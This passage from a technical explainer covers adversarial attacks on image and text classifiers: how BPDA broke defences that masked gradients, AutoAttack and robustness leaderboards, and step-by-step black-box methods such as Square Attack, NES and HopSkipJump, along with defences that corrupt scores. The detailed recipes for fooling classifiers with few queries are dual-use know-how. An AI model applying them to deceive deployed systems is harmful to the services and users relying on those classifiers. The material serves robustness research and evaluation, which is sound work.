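(The remaining masked method was meant to detect adversarial examples, and its own designers didn't present it as a defence.)

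Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves every digit the same. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained against.

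The designers of random resizing tried an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, but dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over the random choices made the full attack practical, and it produced the chosen wrong label every time.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both clean the input before classifying it, using a generative model that has learned what normal images look like. PixelDefend's cleaning step is a long computation. The PixelDefend paper ruled out a direct attack partly because the gradients would vanish, but Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) bypassed that problem.

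The two defences that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the robustness of either below what its designers had claimed. One was the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031.

### Signs that a gradient attack has failed

An engineer can detect masked gradients from an evaluation without knowing their cause. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, each a result that should not occur if the white-box attack is working properly.

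1. **A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.** The many-step attack has probably stuck at a local optimum. A step size that is too small produces the same symptom, as in the cybersecurity experiments where PGD lost to FGSM.
2. **A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.** The white-box attack must be wasting its extra knowledge. On the adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding, examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
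3. **An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.** Without a limit, the adversary could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.** Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 draws. If the boundary is flat in 3,072 dimensions, that many draws have an even chance of success only when the boundary lies within about a thirteenth of the sampling radius. A working gradient attack should easily find something so close.
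5. **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still available under the larger one.

These signs show that the attack has failed, but not why. Random draws also beat gradients on rotated and shifted images because the loss surface was too bumpy, even though no defence had hidden the gradients. In AttackBench, one implementation succeeded on only 38% of images with no limit on the perturbation. Other attacks fooled the same models every time, so the implementation was at fault.

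The absence of all five signs does not prove that the gradients are sound, either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned from the start that the signs might not cover every case, and concluded that each defence needs an attack designed specifically against it.

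### AutoAttack and the leaderboards

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and a designer who wants the defence to look good has little reason to try hard. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, with no settings for the user to choose:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with the scale-free loss;
- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation;
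- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the model's scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each leave 50% of images correctly classified. If they succeed on the same images, the combined robust accuracy is 50%, but if each succeeds on the half that the other misses, it is zero. Croce and Hein found that attacks with similar overall results often succeeded on different images. On some classifiers one attack failed badly, but at least one of the others always worked. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so masking them gives no protection against it. A defence that adds randomness or blocks small changes to the scores could still make it fail.

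The best-known leaderboard, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it covered more than 120 defended models at the time. For each model, RobustBench lists the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Both figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, so a better attack can only lower them.

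Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower bound, so no future attack can push accuracy below it. The 2026 verification competition included classifiers trained to be easy to certify, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. One CIFAR-10 network classified 57.2% of unmodified images correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5% of all test images were safe and ran out of time on 1.3%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. Mądry and colleagues' older network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, but nobody has proved that its true robust accuracy is close to that figure.

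Certification sometimes leaves a wider range. On a wider CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved 60.3% of images safe and timed out on 14.3% after 1,000 seconds each, so the true share of safe images could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

### Text classifiers

With text, an adversary can't take a small step along the gradient, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine". Networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so an adversary with white-box access can multiply the difference between two words' lists by the gradient to estimate how a swap would change the loss. Because the swap is a large jump, the estimate may be inaccurate, and the adversary has to run the model to check it. There are also too many combinations to check them all, since a 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements per word has about 10^34 versions. *Searching for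 a Search Method* (2020) treats the problem as a combinatorial search and compares methods that use only the model's outputs. Greedy search makes the best single swap and repeats, beam search keeps several partly changed sentences at each stage, and population-based search maintains a larger set and generates new candidates from it. The tests cover sentiment classification and judging whether one text follows from another. They hold the allowed swaps or the amount of search constant, because a new attack can otherwise look better just by permitting more swaps. Later verification work avoids the discrete search by letting the adversary move freely among the numbers that represent a whole sentence. In the 2026 competition, the PGD baseline found all 662 adversarial examples that the best verifiers found on two small classifiers of this kind, each with 30 inputs. Many of those points may not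 correspond to any sentence a person could write.

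## Search guided by the model's scores

An adversary who can't see the model's parameters can't run a backward pass, but many services return scores along with the label. Each query then gives the adversary one number, and the adversary needs many of these numbers to work out which changes to the input lower the correct class's lead.

### Measuring the gradient one input at a time

The most direct method is to measure every partial derivative. The adversary raises input i by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and computes

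∂g/∂xᵢ ≈ (g(x + h eᵢ) − g(x − h eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, recount that an early attack called ZOO (for "zeroth-order optimisation") applied such differences to Carlini and Wagner's objective. One gradient takes 2d queries, which is 6,144 for a small colour image and 301,056 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Comparing each raised input with the original score halves the number, but the error then shrinks in proportion to h instead of h². ZOO saves queries by updating a random selection of the inputs at a time, as Royer notes.

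If h is too large, the curvature of the score makes the estimate inaccurate, and if h is too small, rounding hides the change in score. On the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, raising one input by 0.01 moves the score by 0.00018, too little to show on a service that rounds to three decimals. Taminiau, Massart and Grapiglia (2026), in *Riemannian optimization with finite-difference gradient approximations*, adjust h during the search, halving it when the measured gradient is too short to be reliable. They prove that their method brings the gradient's length below a tolerance τ within a number of evaluations proportional to d/τ².

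With an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary needs only the sign of each derivative. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) therefore moves each input to one end of its allowed range and checks whether the score falls. One pass is enough for a linear classifier, as in the grid-search example, but for a network *DeepSearch* repeats the procedure from the new point.

Repeating the basic procedure can produce a cycle that never lands on an adversarial example. In the earlier two-input example, g(u, v) = 1.2 − u − 0.2v + 1.5uv with a budget of 1, the procedure moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then alternates between (−1, −1) and (1, 1) forever. One of its test queries along the way is (1, −1), where the label is wrong, so an adversary who checks the answer to every query would still succeed.

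### Random directions

The adversary can also change all the inputs at once. Let u be a vector of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The change in the score along u, multiplied by u itself, is a very rough estimate of the gradient, and the adversary averages m of them:

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [(g(x + μuᵢ) − g(x)) / μ] uᵢ,

where μ is a small step size. Most of each term points sideways, but the sideways parts differ from draw to draw and tend to cancel. The part along the gradient always has the right sign, because a direction that points against the gradient gives a negative slope and the multiplication turns it round. An attack can then take PGD steps with ĝ in place of the gradient. This is the approach of NES, short for natural evolution strategies.

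Zarzecki and Arabas report that NES needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than taking differences pixel by pixel. NES is faster because the adversary can stop after 50 or 100 directions and take a step with a poor estimate of the gradient, even though a random direction carries no more information than a single input. Its probes also change the score more, which makes the change easier to measure. Changing every input of the linear classifier by 0.01, with random signs, typically moves the score by 0.01, or 55 times as much as changing one input by that amount.

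### Why about d queries replace one backward pass

Accept-or-reject random search uses even less information from each query, only whether the score fell. We can still calculate how quickly its steps line up with the gradient. Suppose the adversary tries k random steps of length 1 on a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, and keeps the steps that lower the score.

1. The component of a random step along the gradient has an average size of 0.8/√d, ignoring its sign.
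2. About half the steps lower the score. Their useful components all point the same way, so k/2 of them add up to 0.4k/√d.
3. Their sideways components are nearly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras k/2 of them add up to a length of only √(k/2).
4. Dividing the useful part by the sideways part gives 0.56√(k/d).

The alignment, meaning the cosine of the angle between the summed steps and the best direction, therefore grows as √(k/d) while k is much smaller than d. For a perturbation of a given length, the alignment is also the fraction of the largest possible score drop that the perturbation achieves. The table gives the alignment for d = 3,072.

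| Queries | Best possible | Random-direction estimate | Accept or reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 30,720 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The "best possible" column is √(k/d). After k queries, the adversary knows the slope in at most k directions. If the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere, the part of it that lies in those directions has a typical length of √(k/d), however the adversary chose them. A backward pass gives an alignment of 1, and an adversary with scores needs about d queries to match it.

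An adversary seldom needs a perfect gradient. On the linear classifier, where r = 0.5, accept-or-reject search with steps of length 0.1 reaches the decision boundary after about 700 queries, with a perturbation of length 1.9. Steps of length 0.02 reduce the perturbation's length to 0.97 but require about 3,500 queries. A single random perturbation of length 1.9 has less than a 1 in 10^46 chance of crossing the same boundary.

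### Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues turned accept-or-reject search into one of the strongest attacks on images. The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget ε, choosing the sign at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a random sign and set the perturbation to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
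3. Query the model. Keep the change if the correct class's lead shrinks, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the image. With 10,000 queries available, the squares' area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that, down to 3 by 3 pixels. Large squares make fast progress at first, and small ones correct details later, much like the shrinking step size in PGD. Throughout the search, every pixel value differs from the original by the full budget, except where that would take it outside the range from 0 to 1.

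An ℓ2 budget doesn't allow this, because a change in one place leaves less of the budget for the rest. The ℓ2 version therefore picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length to enlarge the perturbation in the other.

The table gives the results on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Network | ℓ∞, ε = 0.05: failed | Mean queries | Median | ℓ2, ε = 5: failed | Mean queries | Median |
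|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 0.8% | 377 | 109 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images. The closest ℓ∞ rival, SignHunter, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that the attack still succeeded on 97.9% of images for ViT-B/16, a more recent vision transformer, in tests from October 2026 with the same ℓ∞ budget and only 1,000 queries.

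Square Attack can even beat an adversary who knows the parameters. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, masks its gradients against ℓ2 attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD left 69.2% of images correctly classified from one start and 36.0% from 100 starts, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Without gradient masking, Square Attack can need far more computation to come close to white-box attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, to come within 0.12 percentage points of the best white-box result on the same network in the ℓ∞ norm.

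### Why random search works where random sampling fails

A median of 11 queries is hard to square with the rule that a gradient takes about d queries, since d is 150,528 here. The explanation lies in the budget. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows a perturbation of length ε√d, and if the boundary is flat and r away, the perturbation needs an alignment of only r/(ε√d) to cross it. Accept-or-reject search has an alignment of √(k/πd) after k queries (0.56 is 1/√π). Setting the two equal gives

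k = π(r/ε)².

The dimension cancels because a larger image makes the gradient harder to find, but the same ℓ∞ budget also allows a longer perturbation, which can succeed even in a less accurate direction.

Suppose r is 0.35, the median distance that the augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA found on ImageNet. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 150 queries for random search. Random sampling within the same budget needs a drop of r/ε = 7 standard deviations in a single draw, which happens about once in 800 billion draws. If the boundary were twice as far away, random search would need four times as many queries, while random sampling would need more than 10^44 draws. Random search needs far fewer because it can add up many small gains instead of relying on one draw to be favorable across thousands of pixel values at once.

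The formula assumes a flat boundary and changes with no pattern, so it should describe a plain random search better than it describes Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such a search on ResNet-50, changing randomly scattered pixels with independent signs from a random start. It needed a median of 132 queries and a mean of 393. The median is close to the formula's estimate of 150 partly by luck, because the distances come from another experiment, but the order of magnitude is right.

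By the same argument, the attack on ResNet-50 should need 15 times as many queries with ε = 5 in the ℓ2 norm as with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, because the ℓ2 budget allows a perturbation only about a quarter as long. The median query counts in the table differ by a factor of 15 and the means by a factor of 8.

### Using the structure of images

The √(k/d) ceiling assumes that the gradient could point in any direction. But the gradients of image classifiers have some regularity, and an attack that exploits it needs fewer queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much each part of their design contributes on ResNet-50. All versions in this table start from stripes and change the same number of pixels at each step.

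| Pixels changed | Signs | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent | 401 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | 339 |
| A square | Independent | 153 |
| A rectangle | One per colour channel | 93 |
| A square | One per colour channel | 73 |

They attribute this to the small filters at the start of a convolutional network, each of which adds up a patch of neighbouring pixels with different weights. A scattered change affects each filter only slightly, while a compact one can fill the whole patch. They prove that a square holds the most patches for a given area. With 36 pixels, for example, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 patches of 3 by 3, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. Vision transformers don't use such filters throughout, so the attack's success on ViT-B/16 suggests that compact changes also help for more general reasons.

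The gain in speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the version with independent signs approaches a point where the gradient is zero, if the score is smooth and there is no budget. The proof doesn't cover squares of a single sign. If the gradient alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, its effects can cancel across the square, leaving the search no slope to follow.

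Another option is to search fewer dimensions from the start. Suppose a subspace of m dimensions contains a share q of the gradient's squared length. Searching only that subspace gives an alignment of up to √(qk/m) instead of √(k/d). If the required alignment is at most √q, this reduces the number of queries by a factor of qd/m. A random subspace gives no advantage, because its share q is m/d on average.

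Searching within a well-chosen subspace can save many queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) writes the perturbation as a sum of wave patterns and keeps only the coarse ones, which cuts the number of values to search over from 150,528 to 2,352, a factor of 64. If those patterns hold a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the search needs a sixteenth as many queries as it would in the full space. On CIFAR-10 with coarse patterns and an ℓ2 limit of 3, the paper's own method, in which a group of candidates moves towards its best members, took an average of 173 queries, compared with 314 for NES. Both methods succeeded on nearly every image.

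Other attacks shrink the search in their own ways:

- AutoZOOM searches the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network trained to summarise images in fewer numbers. Zarzecki and Arabas cite a saving of 93% of ZOO's queries.
- Zhang and colleagues change blocks of neighbouring pixels together and later divide the blocks into smaller ones.
- *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a substitute model to decide which pixels to try first, then checks each change with queries to the real one.

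Attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, need a different kind of proposal. Sparse-RS, the best-known random search of this type, swaps changed pixels for new ones much as GRS does, but without using a gradient. *STROKE* (2026) credits its success to well-designed rules for sampling and acceptance. The *STROKE* attack paints a few tilted rectangles over the image. Eight numbers describe each rectangle's position, size, angle and colour, so an attack with ten rectangles has only 80 numbers to search. The rectangles are plainly visible, so this attack suits an adversary who wants to limit how much of the image is covered but does not need to hide the change.

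### Evolving a population

Accept-or-reject search follows a single candidate and can get stuck at a local optimum. Evolutionary methods keep a population of perturbations, combine and mutate the better ones, and discard the worse ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how many local optima there are.

Zarzecki and Arabas tested for local optima with a simple search. It raises randomly chosen pixel values one at a time, keeping each change that doesn't lower the objective, until the model mislabels the image. It then reduces each changed value as far as it can while the image stays mislabeled. They ran the search many times per image with different random seeds. The runs produced different perturbations of varying quality, so they concluded that the problem has many local optima.

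The conclusion is very likely true, since PGD also reaches many separate maxima from different starts, but this test doesn't establish it. The search would give different perturbations on a linear classifier too, even though the nearest adversarial example there is unique. It stops as soon as it has changed enough pixels to cross the boundary, and the seed determines which pixels it changes. Reducing the changes one pixel at a time can't replace poorly chosen pixels with better ones.

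They then compared seven population methods, each with 500 candidates and up to 500 iterations, for a maximum of 250,000 queries. The objective rewarded a low probability for the correct class and subtracted α times the perturbation's squared length. The table gives the success rates for α = 0.1. DE stands for differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones, and the next three methods are variants of it.

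| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | 3% | 61% | 97% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| DE | 4% | 60% | 74% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| JADE | 3% | 51% | 82% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| SHADE | 3% | 40% | 90% | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| SADE | 1% | 38% | 66% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Grey Wolf | 0% | 32% | 62% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
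| INFO | 1% | 26% | 53% | 0% | 50% | 85% |

At ε = 0.01, nearly every attack failed. At ε = 0.1, most methods fooled the ImageNet network on a large majority of images. On CIFAR-10, only three of the seven methods succeeded on more than half of the images, although the paper's text says that most did. The percentages are consistent with samples of 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images, so small differences between methods mean little.

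These are weak results for so many queries. With half the perturbation budget (ε = 0.05), Square Attack fooled a different CIFAR-10 network on 99.4% of images in the October 2026 tests, using 112 queries on average. One reason is probably that the evolutionary algorithm's perturbations were smaller. Its population starts with values spread evenly between −ε and ε, which have a root-mean-square size of 0.058 when ε = 0.1. Its successful perturbations averaged 0.057, so it had recombined the values without making them larger. Square Attack sets almost every value to the limit, which makes its perturbations √3 times as large for the same ε.

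The runs with α = 0 are even odder. Nearly every success came at the first count, which must mean the random starting population, so the evolution that followed added almost nothing. A population evolving towards a higher loss should improve on its random start, with or without a penalty on length. Zarzecki and Arabas used a software library's default settings without tuning them, so the results may reflect those settings more than they reflect evolutionary search.

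### Direct search and Bayesian optimisation

Direct search is similar to accept-or-reject search, but it is older and has more theory behind it. In the basic version Royer describes, the search tries a step of length α in each of a set of directions. If a step improves the objective by more than a small threshold proportional to α², the search moves there and doubles α. If none does, it stays put and halves α.

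A fixed set of directions must include at least one that points somewhat uphill, whatever the gradient is. Moving up and down along each input satisfies this with 2d directions, but the best of them may have an alignment of only 1/√d with the gradient. This worst case occurs in the running example, where all the weights have the same size. Progress per move then shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and each move can take up to 2d queries, so the total number of queries grows as d². Taminiau and colleagues cite a proof that direct search can't avoid this quadratic growth. Finite differences avoid it by combining all d query results into one step, whereas direct search uses one result and discards the rest.

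Choosing directions at random also removes one factor of d. If the search draws a new random direction each time and tries it forwards and backwards, a typical alignment is still about 1/√d, but each attempt takes only two queries, so the total number of queries grows in proportion to d. Royer shows that searching random subspaces of a few dimensions achieves the same rate, and concludes that this is still not enough for adversarial attacks unless the perturbation has some structure.

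Royer uses low-rank perturbations, each the product of two thin matrices. If each colour channel of a small image has its own pair, a rank of 3 leaves 576 numbers to search, while a rank of 16 leaves 3,072, as many as the image itself. Royer tested this on 75 CIFAR-10 images with 30,720 queries each, the number that ten PGD steps with one-sided finite differences would take. Fixed directions did well at low rank, and random ones did better as the rank rose, as the theory predicts.

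Bayesian optimisation tries to get more out of each query by remembering all the earlier ones. It models the unknown score with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that becomes narrower near every point queried. The model also implies a distribution over the gradient, though the adversary never observes one. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, use it in two stages:

1. Make five queries at the points expected to reduce the uncertainty about the gradient most.
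2. Take up to 30 steps, each in the direction with the largest expected drop in score, given that the score drops at all. Update the model after every step.

An earlier method chose the direction most likely to lower the score, which can favour likely but tiny drops. Suppose the model estimates the slope as −2 ± 1 in one direction and −0.2 ± 0.1 in another. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of lowering the score, but the expected drop is ten times as large in the first.

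GRAPE needed an average of 341 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,123 for the next-best Bayesian method and 3,222 for a random baseline. The perturbation limit was generous, at ε = 0.2, and the search varied 1,024 numbers instead of 3,072. The comparison left out Square Attack, which took fewer queries at a quarter of that limit in the October 2026 tests, though on another network. Knowing that neighbouring pixels should change together seems to help more here than a general model of smooth functions.

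### Defences that corrupt the scores

A defender can leave the classifier unchanged and interfere with the scores it returns, most simply by adding noise. On the linear classifier, a step of length 0.1 typically changes the score by 0.0018. If each returned score carries random noise of 0.01, the adversary has to repeat every query about 60 times before the noise in the comparison is as small as the change. Making the step ten times as long helps against noise as much as repeating each query 100 times, which may be why Square Attack's large early squares work well despite noise.

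*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* compares six ways of answering queries on a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries.

| Defence | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Noise added to the input | 80.5% | 24.9% |
| Noise added to the logits | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| Logits multiplied by a random factor | 47.3% | 12.8% |
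| AAA, which bends the scores into a wave | 43.4% | 9.8% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 4.2% |

Gradient Confusion, the paper's own defence, computes the gradient an attacker would want and changes the returned probabilities, but not the label, so that they suggest a different gradient. The paper proves that if the suggested gradient differs from the true one by an angle θ, an attacker taking very small random steps makes the wrong decision at least θ/180° of the time. For an angle of 45°, that is at least one decision in four.

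Such errors don't seem large enough to explain the results. On CIFAR-10, the average angle during an attack was only 25 to 28 degrees. An adversary following a gradient that is off by 27 degrees still makes 89% of the normal progress, and the alignment rule implies that it should need only about a quarter more queries. Yet the ℓ∞ success rate fell by more than two thirds. Successful attacks took an average of 11 queries, down from 112, so attacks either succeeded almost immediately or failed. The altered scores probably contain false low points where the search gets stuck.

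On ImageNet, the probabilities returned by Gradient Confusion differed from the true ones by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as under AAA, so they are less reliable as measures of confidence. AAA also resisted Square Attack better on ViT-B/16, holding it to 26.7% in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 33.8% for Gradient Confusion.

The test of Gradient Confusion against adaptive attackers is less convincing than its main results. One attack averaged ten answers to each query, which can't help because the defence gives the same answer every time a query is repeated. The other was designed against an earlier defence. On ViT-B/16 they succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, less than the ordinary ℓ∞ attack did, though an attack tailored to this defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it. An adversary can also bypass the defence more simply with an attack that reads only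 labels, since Gradient Confusion never changes them.

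## Search with labels only or with a substitute model

Many services return only a label. The objective is then a step function, equal to 0 where the label is right and 1 where it is wrong, so it is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary.

A label-only attack therefore starts from an input that already has a wrong label, however far it is from the original. This input can be another photograph, or random pixels if the model mislabels them. The adversary then uses binary search along the straight line between that input and the original to find a point where the label changes.

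Suppose the starting image for the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs is 20 away from the original and has a score of −0.7, which the adversary can't see. The score falls steadily from 0.5 at the original to −0.7 at the starting image, and reaches zero 41.7% of the way along the line between them.

| Query | Fraction of the way | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | not cat | 0 and 0.5 |
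| 2 | 0.25 | cat | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | cat | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | not cat | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.4063 | cat | 0.4063 and 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.4219 | not cat | 0.4063 and 0.4219 |
| 7 | 0.4141 | cat | 0.4141 and 0.4219 |

After seven queries, the adversary has a misclassified image at a distance of 8.44 and knows that the line crosses the boundary no closer than 8.28. (On a neural network, the line may cross the boundary several times, and the search finds only one crossing.) The nearest adversarial example is at 0.5, so the adversary still has to move along the boundary to a much closer point.

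### Linear and convex classifiers

Labels become informative close to the boundary. If the adversary stands on the boundary of the linear classifier and raises one input slightly, the label "cat" means that the input has a positive weight. Testing every input this way takes another 3,072 queries and gives the signs of all the weights. To compare the sizes of two positive weights, the adversary raises the first input by 0.1 and uses binary search to find how far it must lower the second to return to the boundary. At ten queries per weight, recovering the whole classifier takes about 31,000 queries.

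Lowd and Meek proved in 2005 that an adversary can evade linear classifiers in this way with close to the smallest possible change to the input, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the dimension. They measured the change as a weighted sum of the absolute changes to each feature, like the ℓ1 norm. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2012), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the result to classifiers for which either the correctly labelled inputs or the misclassified ones form a convex set. Polynomially many queries are enough in both cases when the change is measured by the ℓ1 norm.

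An ℓ1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, each of which changes a single input. When the correctly labelled set is convex, a correct label at every corner means that the label is correct throughout the ball, while a wrong label at any corner gives the adversary an adversarial example whose ℓ1 size is the ball's radius. With 3,072 inputs, the adversary can therefore test whether a given ℓ1 budget is enough with 6,144 queries, and can find the smallest such budget by binary search.

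The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms have no such shortcut. Suppose the label is right at every tested point inside a Euclidean ball and wrong everywhere outside the ball. The correctly labelled set could be the whole ball, or only the smallest convex set containing the tested points. To rule out an adversarial example at half the radius, the adversary must have tested a point within 60 degrees of every direction. In 3,072 dimensions, that takes at least 10^191 points. For ℓ∞, every pattern of signs needs a tested point that roughly matches it on three quarters of the inputs, which takes at least 10^174 points.

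The problem is easier if the misclassified set is the convex one. The allowed perturbations also form a convex set in all three norms, so the adversary only has to find out whether two convex sets intersect, which randomised methods can do in polynomially many queries. With a neural network, neither the misclassified set nor its complement is generally guaranteed to be convex. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) therefore set these earlier methods aside in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* as inapplicable to other models.

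### Walking along the boundary

Their own method, the Boundary Attack, starts from random pixels that the model mislabels, or from an image of the target class if the attack is targeted. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image, and query the model.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and query again.
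3. Keep the new point if its label is wrong. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

The attack is an accept-or-reject random search that minimises the distance to the original. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, the input should keep its wrong label after about half of those steps. If it does so much less often, the attack shortens them. The attack adjusts the length of the step towards the original in a similar way, and has converged when that length shrinks to zero.

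Brendel and colleagues report the median squared change per pixel value. The table converts their results to ℓ2 norms.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The Boundary Attack matched gradient attacks without using gradients or scores, but needed about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

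The attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. FGSM failed on these networks. With distillation, the Boundary Attack's distance rose from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. The paper calls the distances "fairly similar", although the CIFAR-10 distance rose by about half. Still, the distilled networks were clearly far less robust than FGSM's failure suggested.

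### Estimating the normal from labels

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use rejected directions as well as accepted ones. At a point x on the boundary, they draw B random directions u of length 1, query x + δu for each, and compute

n̂ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. As in the estimate from scores, the sideways parts tend to cancel, and the average points roughly along the boundary's normal, into the misclassified region.

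By the reasoning used for accept-or-reject search, the estimate has an alignment of about 0.8√(B/d) with the true normal when B is much smaller than d. The corresponding estimate from scores has an alignment of about √(B/d), so at the boundary it takes about 1.6 labels to match one score.

Each round of HopSkipJump has three parts:

1. Binary search towards the original image finds the boundary.
2. Labels around that point give an estimate of the normal. The first round uses 100 directions, and later rounds use more.
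3. The attack steps along the estimated normal, away from the boundary. It halves the step until the label is wrong, and then starts the next round.

Stepping away from the boundary allows a longer move towards the original. In the running example, the first boundary point is 8.3 from the original, and the normal estimated from 100 directions has an alignment of 0.14. A step of length 8.3 along this estimated normal, followed by a binary search back towards the original, typically reaches a boundary point at a distance of 3.5. A second round reduces the distance to 2.4, after about 300 queries in total.

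The binary search has to be precise, because if the point is too far from the boundary, every nearby query returns the same label. For 3,072 inputs and an ℓ2 attack, HopSkipJump narrows the interval to about one part in 170,000, which takes 18 queries. When the starting image is 20 away, the first test steps have length 0.0065, or about a thirtieth of a brightness step per pixel value. Rounding to 8 bits would erase steps this small, so an adversary would need longer ones against a service that accepts only 8-bit images.

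The table gives median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks.

| Data and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label, were much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance for these attacks was still 11 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the method converges to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. Such a point satisfies the conditions for an optimum but may be only a local one.

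### RayS and the search over signs

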